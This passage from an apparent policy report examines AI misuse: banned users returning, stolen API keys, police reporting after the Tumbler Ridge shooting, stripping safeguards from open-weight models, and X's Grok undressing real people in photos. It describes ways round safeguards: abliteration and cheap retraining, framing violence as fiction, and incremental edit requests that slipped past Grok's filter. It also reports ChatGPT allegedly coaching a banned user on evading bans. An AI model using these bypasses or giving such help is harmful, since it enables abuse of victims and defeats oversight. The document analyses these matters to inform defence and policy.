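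The refusal didn't stop the campaign, but the campaign seems to have achieved very little. OpenAI found YouTube videos with fewer than ten views and posts on X that typically got no response. According to the user's report, social media companies took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within the first few days. Those takedowns may well have limited the damage more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

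Criminals also sell one another access to several models at once. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a custom, self-hosted AI for cybercrime. Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. This is partly reassuring, because it suggests that criminals struggle to build good models and still depend on companies that can cut them off. Google disabled the accounts and projects it linked to Xanthorox, but a service that uses several suppliers can survive the loss of one.

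This market is also maturing quickly. In the May edition of the same series, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had moved from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use. Google has also identified an attacker with a working exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and believes the attacker used AI to develop the exploit. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks finding it first may have prevented this.

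Some banned customers soon return. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Some of the virologists' research could have made a virus more dangerous, although Anthropic doesn't accuse them of intending harm. The platform's operator returned within days under new identities, then changed the software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The operator used Claude to write much of the code for this change.

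Strong safeguards on one model can push people towards models with weaker ones. Employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and one from another American company. Anthropic says they switched because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

All this suggests that *s* in the formula for successful attacks, the share of blocked people who find a substitute, is high for organised groups. We can't determine it for attackers in general from the reports. A banned person who returns may appear in a company's records again, but those who move to a rival and those who give up both disappear from them. Published cases also tend to involve persistent groups, so bans may look less effective than they are against casual scammers. A company could reduce this uncertainty by publishing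 how many banned customers it later recognised under new names.

Companies can lower *s* by acting together. Anthropic gave details of the dating-app studio to other AI companies whose models the studio used to produce pictures and suggest replies. It also gave Apple and Google the information they needed to look for the apps in their stores. If every supplier bans the studio in the same week, the studio has to rebuild much more than if only one does. Open-weight models would still be available to anyone who can run them.

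### Stolen access keys

Most users and developers have no direct connection to these attacks. The main exception is a developer who fails to protect an access key. An access key, or API key, is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the account to charge. Anyone who copies the key can use the model on that account.

In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist spent a month hacking European political parties, media organisations and think tanks using only stolen keys. Developers had accidentally left the keys in publicly available software, and the activist rotated among them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets. One theft yielded about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. The activist put stolen data into a search engine on the dark web where visitors could look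 up supporters of a political movement by name.

The ShinyHunters affiliates stole keys from companies they broke into. They used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A Russian-speaking extortionist took the keys of a company that supplies AI services, then used the same approach against about 30 AI companies in four days. Anthropic says every stolen Claude key came from a customer's systems, not its own.

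A stolen API key gives an attacker more than free use of an AI model. The thief can also sell the key, or hide behind it, because the activity appears under an honest customer's name. Banning the account is then harder, since it would cut off a legitimate business. Google reports a thriving black market in such keys, so an attacker who can't find one may be able to buy one.

People who don't write software can also accidentally provide accounts for attackers to misuse. One group offered cheap access to Claude through an unofficial website. Its customers got a different model, and the software they installed stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

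The inefficacy argument is weaker here than it is for a cancelled subscription, because the developers whose keys the activist used did supply part of an attack, though unintentionally. A determined thief who can't get one key can look for another. But keeping keys out of published code and buying access only from authorised sellers takes little effort, so these precautions are worthwhile even if they rarely prevent an attack. They also protect the key's owner from being charged for the thief's use. None of the companies has published how many attacks use stolen keys, so the total benefit is unknown.

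### When a company should tell the police

Banning a dangerous person's account still leaves them free to act. This became a public issue after the mass shooting at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI said it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about violence. It said it had considered telling the Canadian police, but decided it had not seen a credible or imminent plan. After the shooting, OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting users to police, so that it could report someone who hadn't discussed a specific target, method and time. It said it would have reported the shooter's account under the new criteria.

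The ban didn't end the shooter's use of ChatGPT. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), a September investigation by Mark Follman in *Mother Jones* alleged that ChatGPT gave the shooter tips on avoiding another ban. ChatGPT also reportedly explained how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction.

These are still allegations. The Canadian Press (2026) notes in *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* that the article doesn't describe its sources. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that Follman was still seeking answers from OpenAI in late September. Several lawsuits against OpenAI over the shooting may establish more of the facts.

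Courts have considered a similar question about therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. But a therapist has met the patient and is trained to judge whether a threat is serious. An AI company may have only an email address and some conversations that could be a plan, a fantasy or part of a novel.

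The number of users makes this much harder. Suppose that 1,000 of a company's one billion users are planning serious violence. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users would flag 900 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. If the company reported them all to the police, fewer than 1% of its reports would concern a real plan. If human reviewers first dismissed 99% of the false alarms and 10% of the real cases, the police would get 810 correct reports and about 1,000 mistaken ones.

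A mistaken report to the police can send armed officers to the home of a crime novelist, or of someone who told a chatbot about violent thoughts because they wanted help. If people expect this, some will stop looking for help. In some countries, the police themselves are the danger. It would be perverse for a company to ban a government for using AI to hunt dissidents and then report the dissidents' angry conversations to that government.

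An AI company shouldn't automatically report everyone it bans to the police, and for most spam or minor fraud a ban is probably enough. The case for reporting is much stronger when someone may be about to kill people, because the harm is irreversible and the police can do things the company can't, such as find out whether the person has a gun. Requiring a named target and a date before reporting is too strict, because people who plan violence have no reason to tell a chatbot everything.

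The best time to decide whether to report someone is when the company bans their account, because it may lose track of them afterwards. Trained staff should make that decision, with a lower threshold for reporting if the person has tried to evade safeguards or has returned after an earlier ban. The company has to recognise banned people who open new accounts, both to apply that rule and to make its bans work.

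## What developers can control after releasing a model's weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights has no accounts to ban or conversations to report to the police. It can still limit misuse, mostly through decisions it makes before the release.

### Controls that end with the download

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can check requests and answers | The developer sees nothing |
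| Rate limits | The developer can cap each account's requests | Only the user's hardware sets a limit |
| Bans | The developer can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Updates | A fix reaches every user at once | A fix reaches only those who install it |
| Recall | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |

OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

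Developers can publish filters along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, such filters still prevent some accidental misuse and deter people with little skill. Someone with their own copy of a model can also remove the watermarks that identify its pictures as AI-generated, whereas a hosted service can put them on every picture it makes.

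Hosting a model doesn't make its safeguards permanent either. Toh and Jain mention researchers who removed a hosted model's safety training through its developer's customisation service. But a developer can detect this on its own servers and cut off the customer's access.

### Why safety training can be undone

A model learns most of what it knows in the first stage of training, from a large amount of text. Later safety training teaches it to refuse certain requests but doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them. Someone who has the weights therefore only needs to change the model's tendency to refuse. They can train it a little more on examples of compliant answers, or use "abliteration", which edits the weights to suppress the internal pattern that leads to a refusal.

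Removing the protections from a released model doesn't cost much. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes a team that stripped most of them from a large model for under $200. Sokhansanj also tested 20 altered models on requests for things like election disinformation and criminal instructions. They complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. Some small altered models complied as often as models five times their size. But compliance rates don't measure the quality of the answers, and a small model that agrees to write malware may write malware that doesn't work.

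Researchers have tried to make safety training harder to remove. One approach, "unlearning", trains a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that people can reverse it by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. *Open Technical Problems* concludes that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make that retraining burdensome.

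Only one person has to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, because that person can upload the altered model for others to download, including people with no technical skill. With a hosted model, every attacker has to get past the safeguards themselves. Raising the cost of removing an open-weight model's safeguards from $200 to $20,000 would stop most individuals from doing it themselves, but it would protect the public only if nobody who paid shared the result.

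### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data, for instance by removing papers on how to make viruses more dangerous. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which takes much more data and expertise than teaching it to stop refusing.

*Open Technical Problems* describes experiments in which this filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. In one, by O'Brien and colleagues, the filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model but also removed many harmless documents. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that filtered models resist harmful retraining far better than models whose developers add protections afterwards, and do no worse on unrelated tasks.

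However, filtering the training data proved ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to work out why some attempts succeed and others fail. Removing a whole scientific field seems to work better than removing a narrow topic or filtering out a tendency such as rudeness. A filtered model can still use a dangerous document that somebody gives it or that it finds through a search tool. A developer may also discover a mistake in the filter only after an expensive training run, and correcting it could mean starting again.

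This makes filtering training data a promising protection against biological weapons but a poor one against fraud, because a model trained only on honest letters can still write dishonest ones. Hacking falls in between, because the knowledge that helps an intruder find a flaw also helps a programmer fix it, and few developers would want to sell a model with no knowledge of computer security.

### Testing a model that other people will change

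Tests of an open-weight model in its original form can miss much of the danger. Toh and Jain argue that a good result for the original is weak evidence of how safe the versions other people make from it will be. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends that, before release, developers remove their own models' safeguards and train the models for harmful tasks, to find out the worst a capable adversary could get from them.

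Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI assessed how well it would resist tampering. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that the best models in the comparison came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Such scores can exaggerate the danger, since models with expert-level scores barely helped the beginners in the Boston laboratory.

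A test result can also go out of date, because the same weights may become more useful to attackers if someone later connects them to better software for running programs and searching the web.

### Use policies and licences

Developers can also tell people what they may not do with a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. It distinguishes three layers of governance: the model card, a page that gives users information about the model; the acceptable use policy, which sets norms; and the licence, which sets legal conditions.

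Nearly all the models (498) had a model card, and 425 had an explicit licence, but only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy. These figures count models rather than developers, so a company with many popular models has a large effect on them. The 21.2% excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Including Qwen would raise the share to about 40%, though many people who download those models will never have seen the policy.

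Even a policy that people see may not bind them. Downloaders often haven't agreed to anything, and American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Many policies also conflict with the model's licence. Of the 500 models, 61.4% had a permissive open-source licence, which typically lets people use the model for any purpose, so a separate list of forbidden uses has little legal force. The licence may be weak too, because it relies on copyright, which requires a human author. Courts may decide that weights produced by a training program don't have one.

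The terms become harder to enforce as a model passes from one person to the next. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) cites an argument that the first person to receive a model doesn't have to enforce the terms against the second, and that the developer can't sue that second person either. The developer would also first have to find out about the violation, which usually happens on someone else's computer.

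According to the same paper, companies will probably comply anyway because breaking the terms exposes them to legal risk. A use policy might therefore stop an established firm from adding a model to a surveillance product, but it will do little to deter an anonymous scammer.

In one case a licence did have an effect, though a hosting site enforced it rather than a court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face removed models related to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023. Its staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence, and the company later said that the rights holder had asked for the removal. Meta's licence, which prohibited military use, seems to have been less effective. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models anyway.

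Chae and colleagues propose standard use policies, licences written for open-weight models, and "safety cards" that state where a model came from and how its developer tested it. These would address the missing notice and the conflicting terms, but wouldn't help a developer find out who is breaking the rules.

### How many altered models there are

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted downloadable models that people had adapted to make pictures of a particular real person. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, it found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people depicted weren't famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Making such a model took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes.

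They also went through 15,349 models from two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and labelled by hand those that depicted real people. About 2,080 did, and 96% of those depicted women. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate any images and relied on the models' names, tags and descriptions. Their figures don't measure how many fake nudes people made, because someone could download a model and never use it, or use it to make thousands of pictures, and some of the pictures would be harmless.

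Hosting sites had some influence over which models were available. In the hand-labelled sample, 18% of the models on Civitai were of real people, compared with 4% on Hugging Face. At the time, Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented, while Civitai mainly prohibited sexual depictions of them. The two samples aren't fully comparable, because Civitai's included only the kind of model most often used for deepfakes. Civitai's ban on realistic depictions of children provides better evidence. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models built for child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models of real-looking children there.

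Bengio and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models are the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for language models using words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered" and found 8,608 repositories, or pages that each usually hold one model. The search terms also included "roleplay", so the count may include some models whose makers never removed safeguards. The top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads. Hugging Face counts repeat downloads by the same person, so the download figures don't show how many people downloaded the models.

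10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives newer figures covering January 2024 to early March 2026. The company had an AI model sort 17,727 candidate repositories and identified 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. No human checked the sorting. After a program that removes refusals with a single command appeared in late 2025, production rose from about 89 new altered models a month to about 338. The two studies counted different things, so the difference between their totals doesn't measure growth.

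Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. At least one of them mostly converts ordinary models and includes altered ones incidentally. The account holders have far more influence over misuse than an ordinary user, because a decision by one of them can affect thousands of downloads. If they stopped, others could take over, but perhaps not immediately or as efficiently. One of the three accounts had published 936 copies. Its models are no longer on Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says further copies remain elsewhere.

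10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the software-sharing site GitHub that use altered models. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, built for hacking, fraud or something similar, and the rest as ambiguous. Most probably have few users, since they average only about seven "stars", or bookmarks, each. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, months before the surge in altered models, as Ollama, a service that makes models easy to install, matured. This suggests that convenience limits use more than supply does, so making altered models harder to install could reduce casual misuse even if they all stayed online.

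None of these counts measures crimes. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* comes closer to measuring use. The security company and another firm, Censys, scanned the internet for 293 days and found 175,000 publicly reachable computers running open models without the monitoring that large platforms provide. About 23,000 of them accounted for most of the activity. The scan doesn't show whether a computer was used for a student's experiment or a scam operation.

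Most of the other evidence of misuse is anecdotal. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* mentions people who said they had used altered models to make pornography, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used one to research explosives. Misuse reports from companies that host their models are incomplete, but nobody is in a position to write such reports for open-weight models.

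### How far open models trail hosted ones

Open models' missing safeguards would matter less if those models were years behind hosted ones, because only hosted models could then provide the most dangerous help. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's estimates, put the average lag at around three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had been four months behind the best hosted ones since January. In October 2026, it estimated that open models were six to seven months behind on hacking.

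Government testers found similar results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best hosted models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar to a hosted model from December 2025 overall and to one from February 2026 at hacking.

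The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may tune their models to do well on public tests, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles an unfamiliar task.

Under the assumptions Commey uses in his formula for substitution, 39% of sophisticated attackers still have no substitute after a year. If their average wait fell to six months, only about 14% would still have none by then. Less skilled attackers may wait longer because the largest open models need expensive hardware, but Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the abilities of the best models reach consumer computers within a year.

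### The case for open weights

People who favour open weights can acknowledge all of these risks and still argue that the benefits are larger, or that hosted models have their own dangers.

The simplest benefit of releasing a model's weights is privacy. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company, and a lawyer can do the same with a client's confession. A clinic without a reliable internet connection can also use the model. People can adapt open models to languages and professions that a large company might neglect.

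Open weights also allow research that isn't possible through a chat interface. Scientists need a model's parameters to study how it works inside. Having the weights also lets them repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whereas the developer of a hosted model may change it halfway through a study. *Open Technical Problems* gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the best available.

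Releasing a model's weights also lets outsiders check the developer's claims about it without asking permission. Developers of hosted models can preserve part of this benefit by giving selected researchers special access, but a company that chooses its own auditors can leave out its harshest critics.

The argument about power matters most for misuse. If the best models run only on the servers of a few companies, those companies decide who may use them and at what price, and a government can put pressure on all of them at once. A future government that wanted to watch its citizens' conversations with AI would find this much easier if the conversations all passed through five companies. Open weights let people use a model without going through those companies.

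Open-weight models can also help with defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated, arguing that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

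Some of these benefits are better established than others. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic value of open-weight AI, so estimates tend to be based on research on open-source software. Scientists can't reproduce a model's training from its weights alone, because they would also need the data and code. Privacy protects patients, but it also protects abusers such as the Malian intelligence service, which runs its surveillance system locally.

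### How both sides use marginal risk

Supporters of a release often argue that it adds little to what people can already get. For example, Zhang reports that in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, open models from DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, did about as well as gpt-oss on the biology test, so an attacker could already get that kind of help elsewhere. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

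Opponents can use the same idea by choosing a different baseline. A hosted model of equal ability isn't equally useful to a criminal if it refuses requests and its developer bans accounts. In the earlier hypothetical example, a supplier blocks 900 of 1,000 attackers, but 550 attacks still succeed. Suppose somebody then releases an open model that is no more capable than the hosted one but raises the share of blocked attackers who find a substitute from 50% to 90%. The number of successful attacks becomes

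1,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 910

The release causes 360 more attacks even though it adds no new ability. If most of the 900 already had a good open model, a similar release would add very few. A release should therefore be compared with what attackers can actually get after safeguards, which is hard to measure when nobody knows how many of them use open models.

### A framework for deciding what to release

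The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026 by Z.AI and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, tries to turn these arguments into a procedure. Developers consider who could misuse the model, where people will run it, what it could do after an expert has altered it, and how well society could withstand the harm. They then place it in one of three zones:

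- Green: the risk is acceptable even from altered versions, so the developer releases the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as releasing the model in stages, giving it only to vetted researchers or offering it as a hosted service first.
- Red: the model crosses a line for a severe danger such as biological weapons, so the developer suspends the release.

Under the framework, open models warrant more caution than hosted ones of the same ability because safeguards can't reduce their risk as much. The framework also bases the level of testing on marginal risk. A model that exceeds the best hosted ones should get the most thorough testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only lighter checks. This rule could become too lenient as AI improves, because a model well behind the best can still be dangerous. The red lines are meant to catch such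 a model, but this works only if developers test for them properly.

The framework is voluntary, gives no formula for combining its four considerations, and allows for different developers reaching different conclusions about the same model. That is a serious weakness when one release is enough to enable misuse, because the least cautious developer decides for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse. Z.AI also has a commercial interest in rules that let it keep releasing models. Governments haven't filled the gap. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing models' hacking abilities apparently doesn't cover open ones.

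Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, from August 2026, is the framework's example of a staged release. Z.AI first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights last. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received them. Staging the release hadn't removed this ability, and Z.AI can't remove it from the copies people now have. Firefox's developers can still make the ability less useful by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

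## What changed when X restricted Grok's image editing

A company that hosts its own model can change in a day what every user can do with it. The social network X did this in January 2026, after users had its chatbot, Grok, undress women and children in photographs. Researchers counted the pictures, and one group counted them both before and after the change, so this is a rare chance to see how much one company's decision affects misuse.

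Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which has a public account on X. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) compare this single request with older methods, in which an abuser had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere else.

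Requests to undress people grew throughout December 2025. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X introduced a photo-editing feature on 29 December. It limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January it announced that nobody could use Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothing.

### How many pictures Grok made

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January, and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualised. If that share held for all 4.6 million, Grok made about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days.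 In the sample, 101 sexualised pictures seemed to show children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

Sampling error in the larger figure should be within about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 30,000 pictures either way. The figure for children is proportionally less precise because it rests on only 101 pictures. Even if CCDH sorted them all correctly, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

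Mistakes in the sorting could matter much more. If the AI wrongly labelled 5% of all the pictures as sexualised, the total would be about 230,000 too high. CCDH's definition was also broad and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. CCDH couldn't tell whether the people had consented or whether the original photographs were already sexualised, so a woman who had Grok change the colour of her own bikini would count.

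Such cases were probably a small minority. Fontana and colleagues later examined 1,526 conversations in which Grok had sexualised someone at a user's request, and found only 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture. But those conversations took place after X imposed the limits, when only paying users could make pictures, so the proportion may have been different in early January.

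A separate analysis for the *New York Times* reached a lower total. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used two AI models to sort 525,000 pictures and checked some of the results by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million (41%) of the 4.4 million pictures Grok posted in nine days were sexualised pictures of women. CCDH's total also included men and children, and its figure for women alone was almost two million, close to the *Times* estimate.

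### Whether the limits caused the fall

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates technology companies, reports in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that 53% of about 20,000 pictures collected between 25 December and 1 January showed people in "minimal attire". On 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%. Paying users made 22% of the pictures before the first limit and nearly all of them afterwards.

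The number of pictures of people in minimal attire must have fallen even further than their share, because the first limit also reduced how many pictures Grok made of any kind. If the total fell by half, for example, there would have been at most five such pictures after the limits for every 53 before, a fall of about 91%.

AI Forensics measured the fall on or before the day X announced the second limit, which doesn't fit a simple account in which that limit caused it. X may have been adding safeguards before it said so, which is how AI Forensics interprets the result. Paying users may also have always made fewer of these pictures. But for the first limit alone to lower the share from 53% to 10%, about 10% of paying users' pictures would have had to show people in minimal attire all along, compared with about 65% of everyone else's. Such a large difference seems unlikely, though nobody has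 published those figures.

The craze might also have ended by itself, since a joke that spreads quickly can go out of fashion quickly. After Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini on 31 December, Grok made 4.4 million pictures in nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before. However, most of the period AI Forensics first studied was before Musk's post, and about half of the pictures in that sample already showed people in minimal attire. The joke therefore explains the number of pictures better than their content.

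Publicity could have increased or reduced the number of requests. People learned from news reports what Grok could do, but the coverage also made it more embarrassing to ask. On 3 January, Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, which may have frightened some users.

The strongest evidence that the limits mattered comes from Conger and colleagues, who found that after the second announcement Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Waning interest would explain fewer requests, but not why Grok ignored the ones it still received. X's changes probably caused most of the fall on X, though we can't say exactly how much.

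### What continued after the limits

The limits applied to Grok's account on X, but its separate app and website kept making sexual pictures. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 users' conversations and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, some of it involving people who appeared to be minors. These pictures were far more explicit than those on X.

Blocked users could therefore switch to the same company's website, but nobody has published how many did. Comparing use of the website before and after the limits would have shown this, and would have helped test whether the craze was ending anyway. Moving to the website changes the harm, because a picture made there doesn't automatically appear under the victim's own post. But the person who made it can still post it or send it to the victim's employer.

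Some abuse also continued on X. Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, and could analyse 50,041 in which it had made a picture. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these. A human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 of them, about 3% of the 50,041, a user had asked Grok to sexualise a real person and it had complied.

The difference between 10% and 3% doesn't establish a further fall, because AI Forensics counted every picture of someone in minimal attire, while Fontana and colleagues counted only those that followed an explicit request. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the limits and say they can't tell whether the abuse rose or fell. They also studied only conversations that produced a picture, so their figures don't show how often Grok refused.

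The study found that many users got past the limits by asking for a series of small changes, such as a more open shirt, a more transparent fabric or a different pose. Each request could be innocent in a fashion shoot, so a filter that looks for words like "naked" would miss most of them. Fontana and colleagues recommend that X check the whole conversation, including the original photograph, before Grok posts anything.

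Later tests found similar gaps. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters tests in which Grok still sexualised people even when the user said those people hadn't consented. A model can tell from the prompt alone that it should refuse such a request.

### The people who made the pictures

This misuse involved ordinary users of a social network, while most kinds in company reports involve criminals, propagandists or spies. AI Forensics found that simple requests worked without any need to trick Grok. About 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to somebody else's post, and 83% of the people who asked for pictures appeared to be men.

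For these users, the inefficacy argument fails. A man who uses Grok to undress a colleague in a photo harms her, however many other women's photos Grok edits this way that day. If he doesn't do it, that picture usually doesn't get made. The total harm came from decisions like his, and each user had full control over his own part of it.

But a person could do little about the three million such pictures that others made by not making any. X could prevent a large share of them by changing one product, because all the requests went through it.

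The episode also suggests that a developer can influence how many people attempt misuse. The earlier formula for successful attacks treated *N*, the number of would-be attackers, as fixed, but here *N* seems to have grown once the tool was convenient and the company's owner had made a joke of it. Undressing websites and downloadable deepfake models already existed, but far fewer people had used them to humiliate strangers in public. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest deepfake forums, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. A video takes more work than a picture, so that figure isn't directly comparable with Grok's, but the gap is still enormous.

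By the spring, a small group of users was responsible for many of the remaining cases on X. The 1,526 cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed involved 839 users, about 4% of those who had asked Grok for pictures. Nine of them accounted for a fifth of the cases, roughly 34 each on average, and 170 repeat users accounted for more than half. X could have prevented that half by banning the 170, if none of them had come back. There is no similar count for early January, so it isn't clear whether the limits had discouraged casual users or a few people had always made many of the pictures.

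### How pressure on X built up

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January | French authorities open an investigation after two members of parliament raise the issue |
| 5 January | AI Forensics publishes its first count |
| 7 January | *Wired* and AI Forensics report on explicit pictures from Grok's website |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 9 January | X limits picture-making to paying users |
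| 12 January | The British regulator Ofcom opens an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation, and X announces further limits |
| 22 January | CCDH and the *New York Times* publish their estimates |

Victims were the first to object, but their individual complaints to X seem to have achieved little. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl, says users had Grok edit pictures of her to put her in lingerie and remove her hijab. According to her later lawsuit, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), she reported the pictures around 2 January, and X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. She went to the police the next day, and more than a week later they advised her to make her account private. A court hasn't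 yet tested these claims.

Her account is consistent with an earlier experiment by Qiwei and colleagues, which Fontana and colleagues describe. The researchers reported sexual pictures to X as non-consensual, and X removed none within three weeks, but it quickly removed pictures they reported as copyright violations. A victim who took the original photograph herself may therefore have more success with a copyright complaint.

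Complaints had more effect once journalists, researchers and politicians took them up. X had a commercial reason to leave the feature alone, since its head of product said on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever. But within about a week X had restricted the feature twice, first a day after the Commission's order and then two days after Ofcom opened its case and two countries blocked Grok.

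We can't tell from these dates which event mattered most, or whether X would have acted without any of them. The first limit may also have suited X, because it gave people a reason to subscribe. The estimates of millions of pictures can't have caused either limit, since they came out more than a week after the second.

X restricted Grok on its own platform but not on Grok's separate app and website, which suggests that regulators had an influence, because the relevant laws mostly covered only the platform. The EU's Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, applied to X but not to Grok's app and website. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that British law limited what the regulator could do about standalone chatbots. Public embarrassment could also explain the pattern, because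 the pictures on X were the ones everybody could see.

### Investigations and lawsuits

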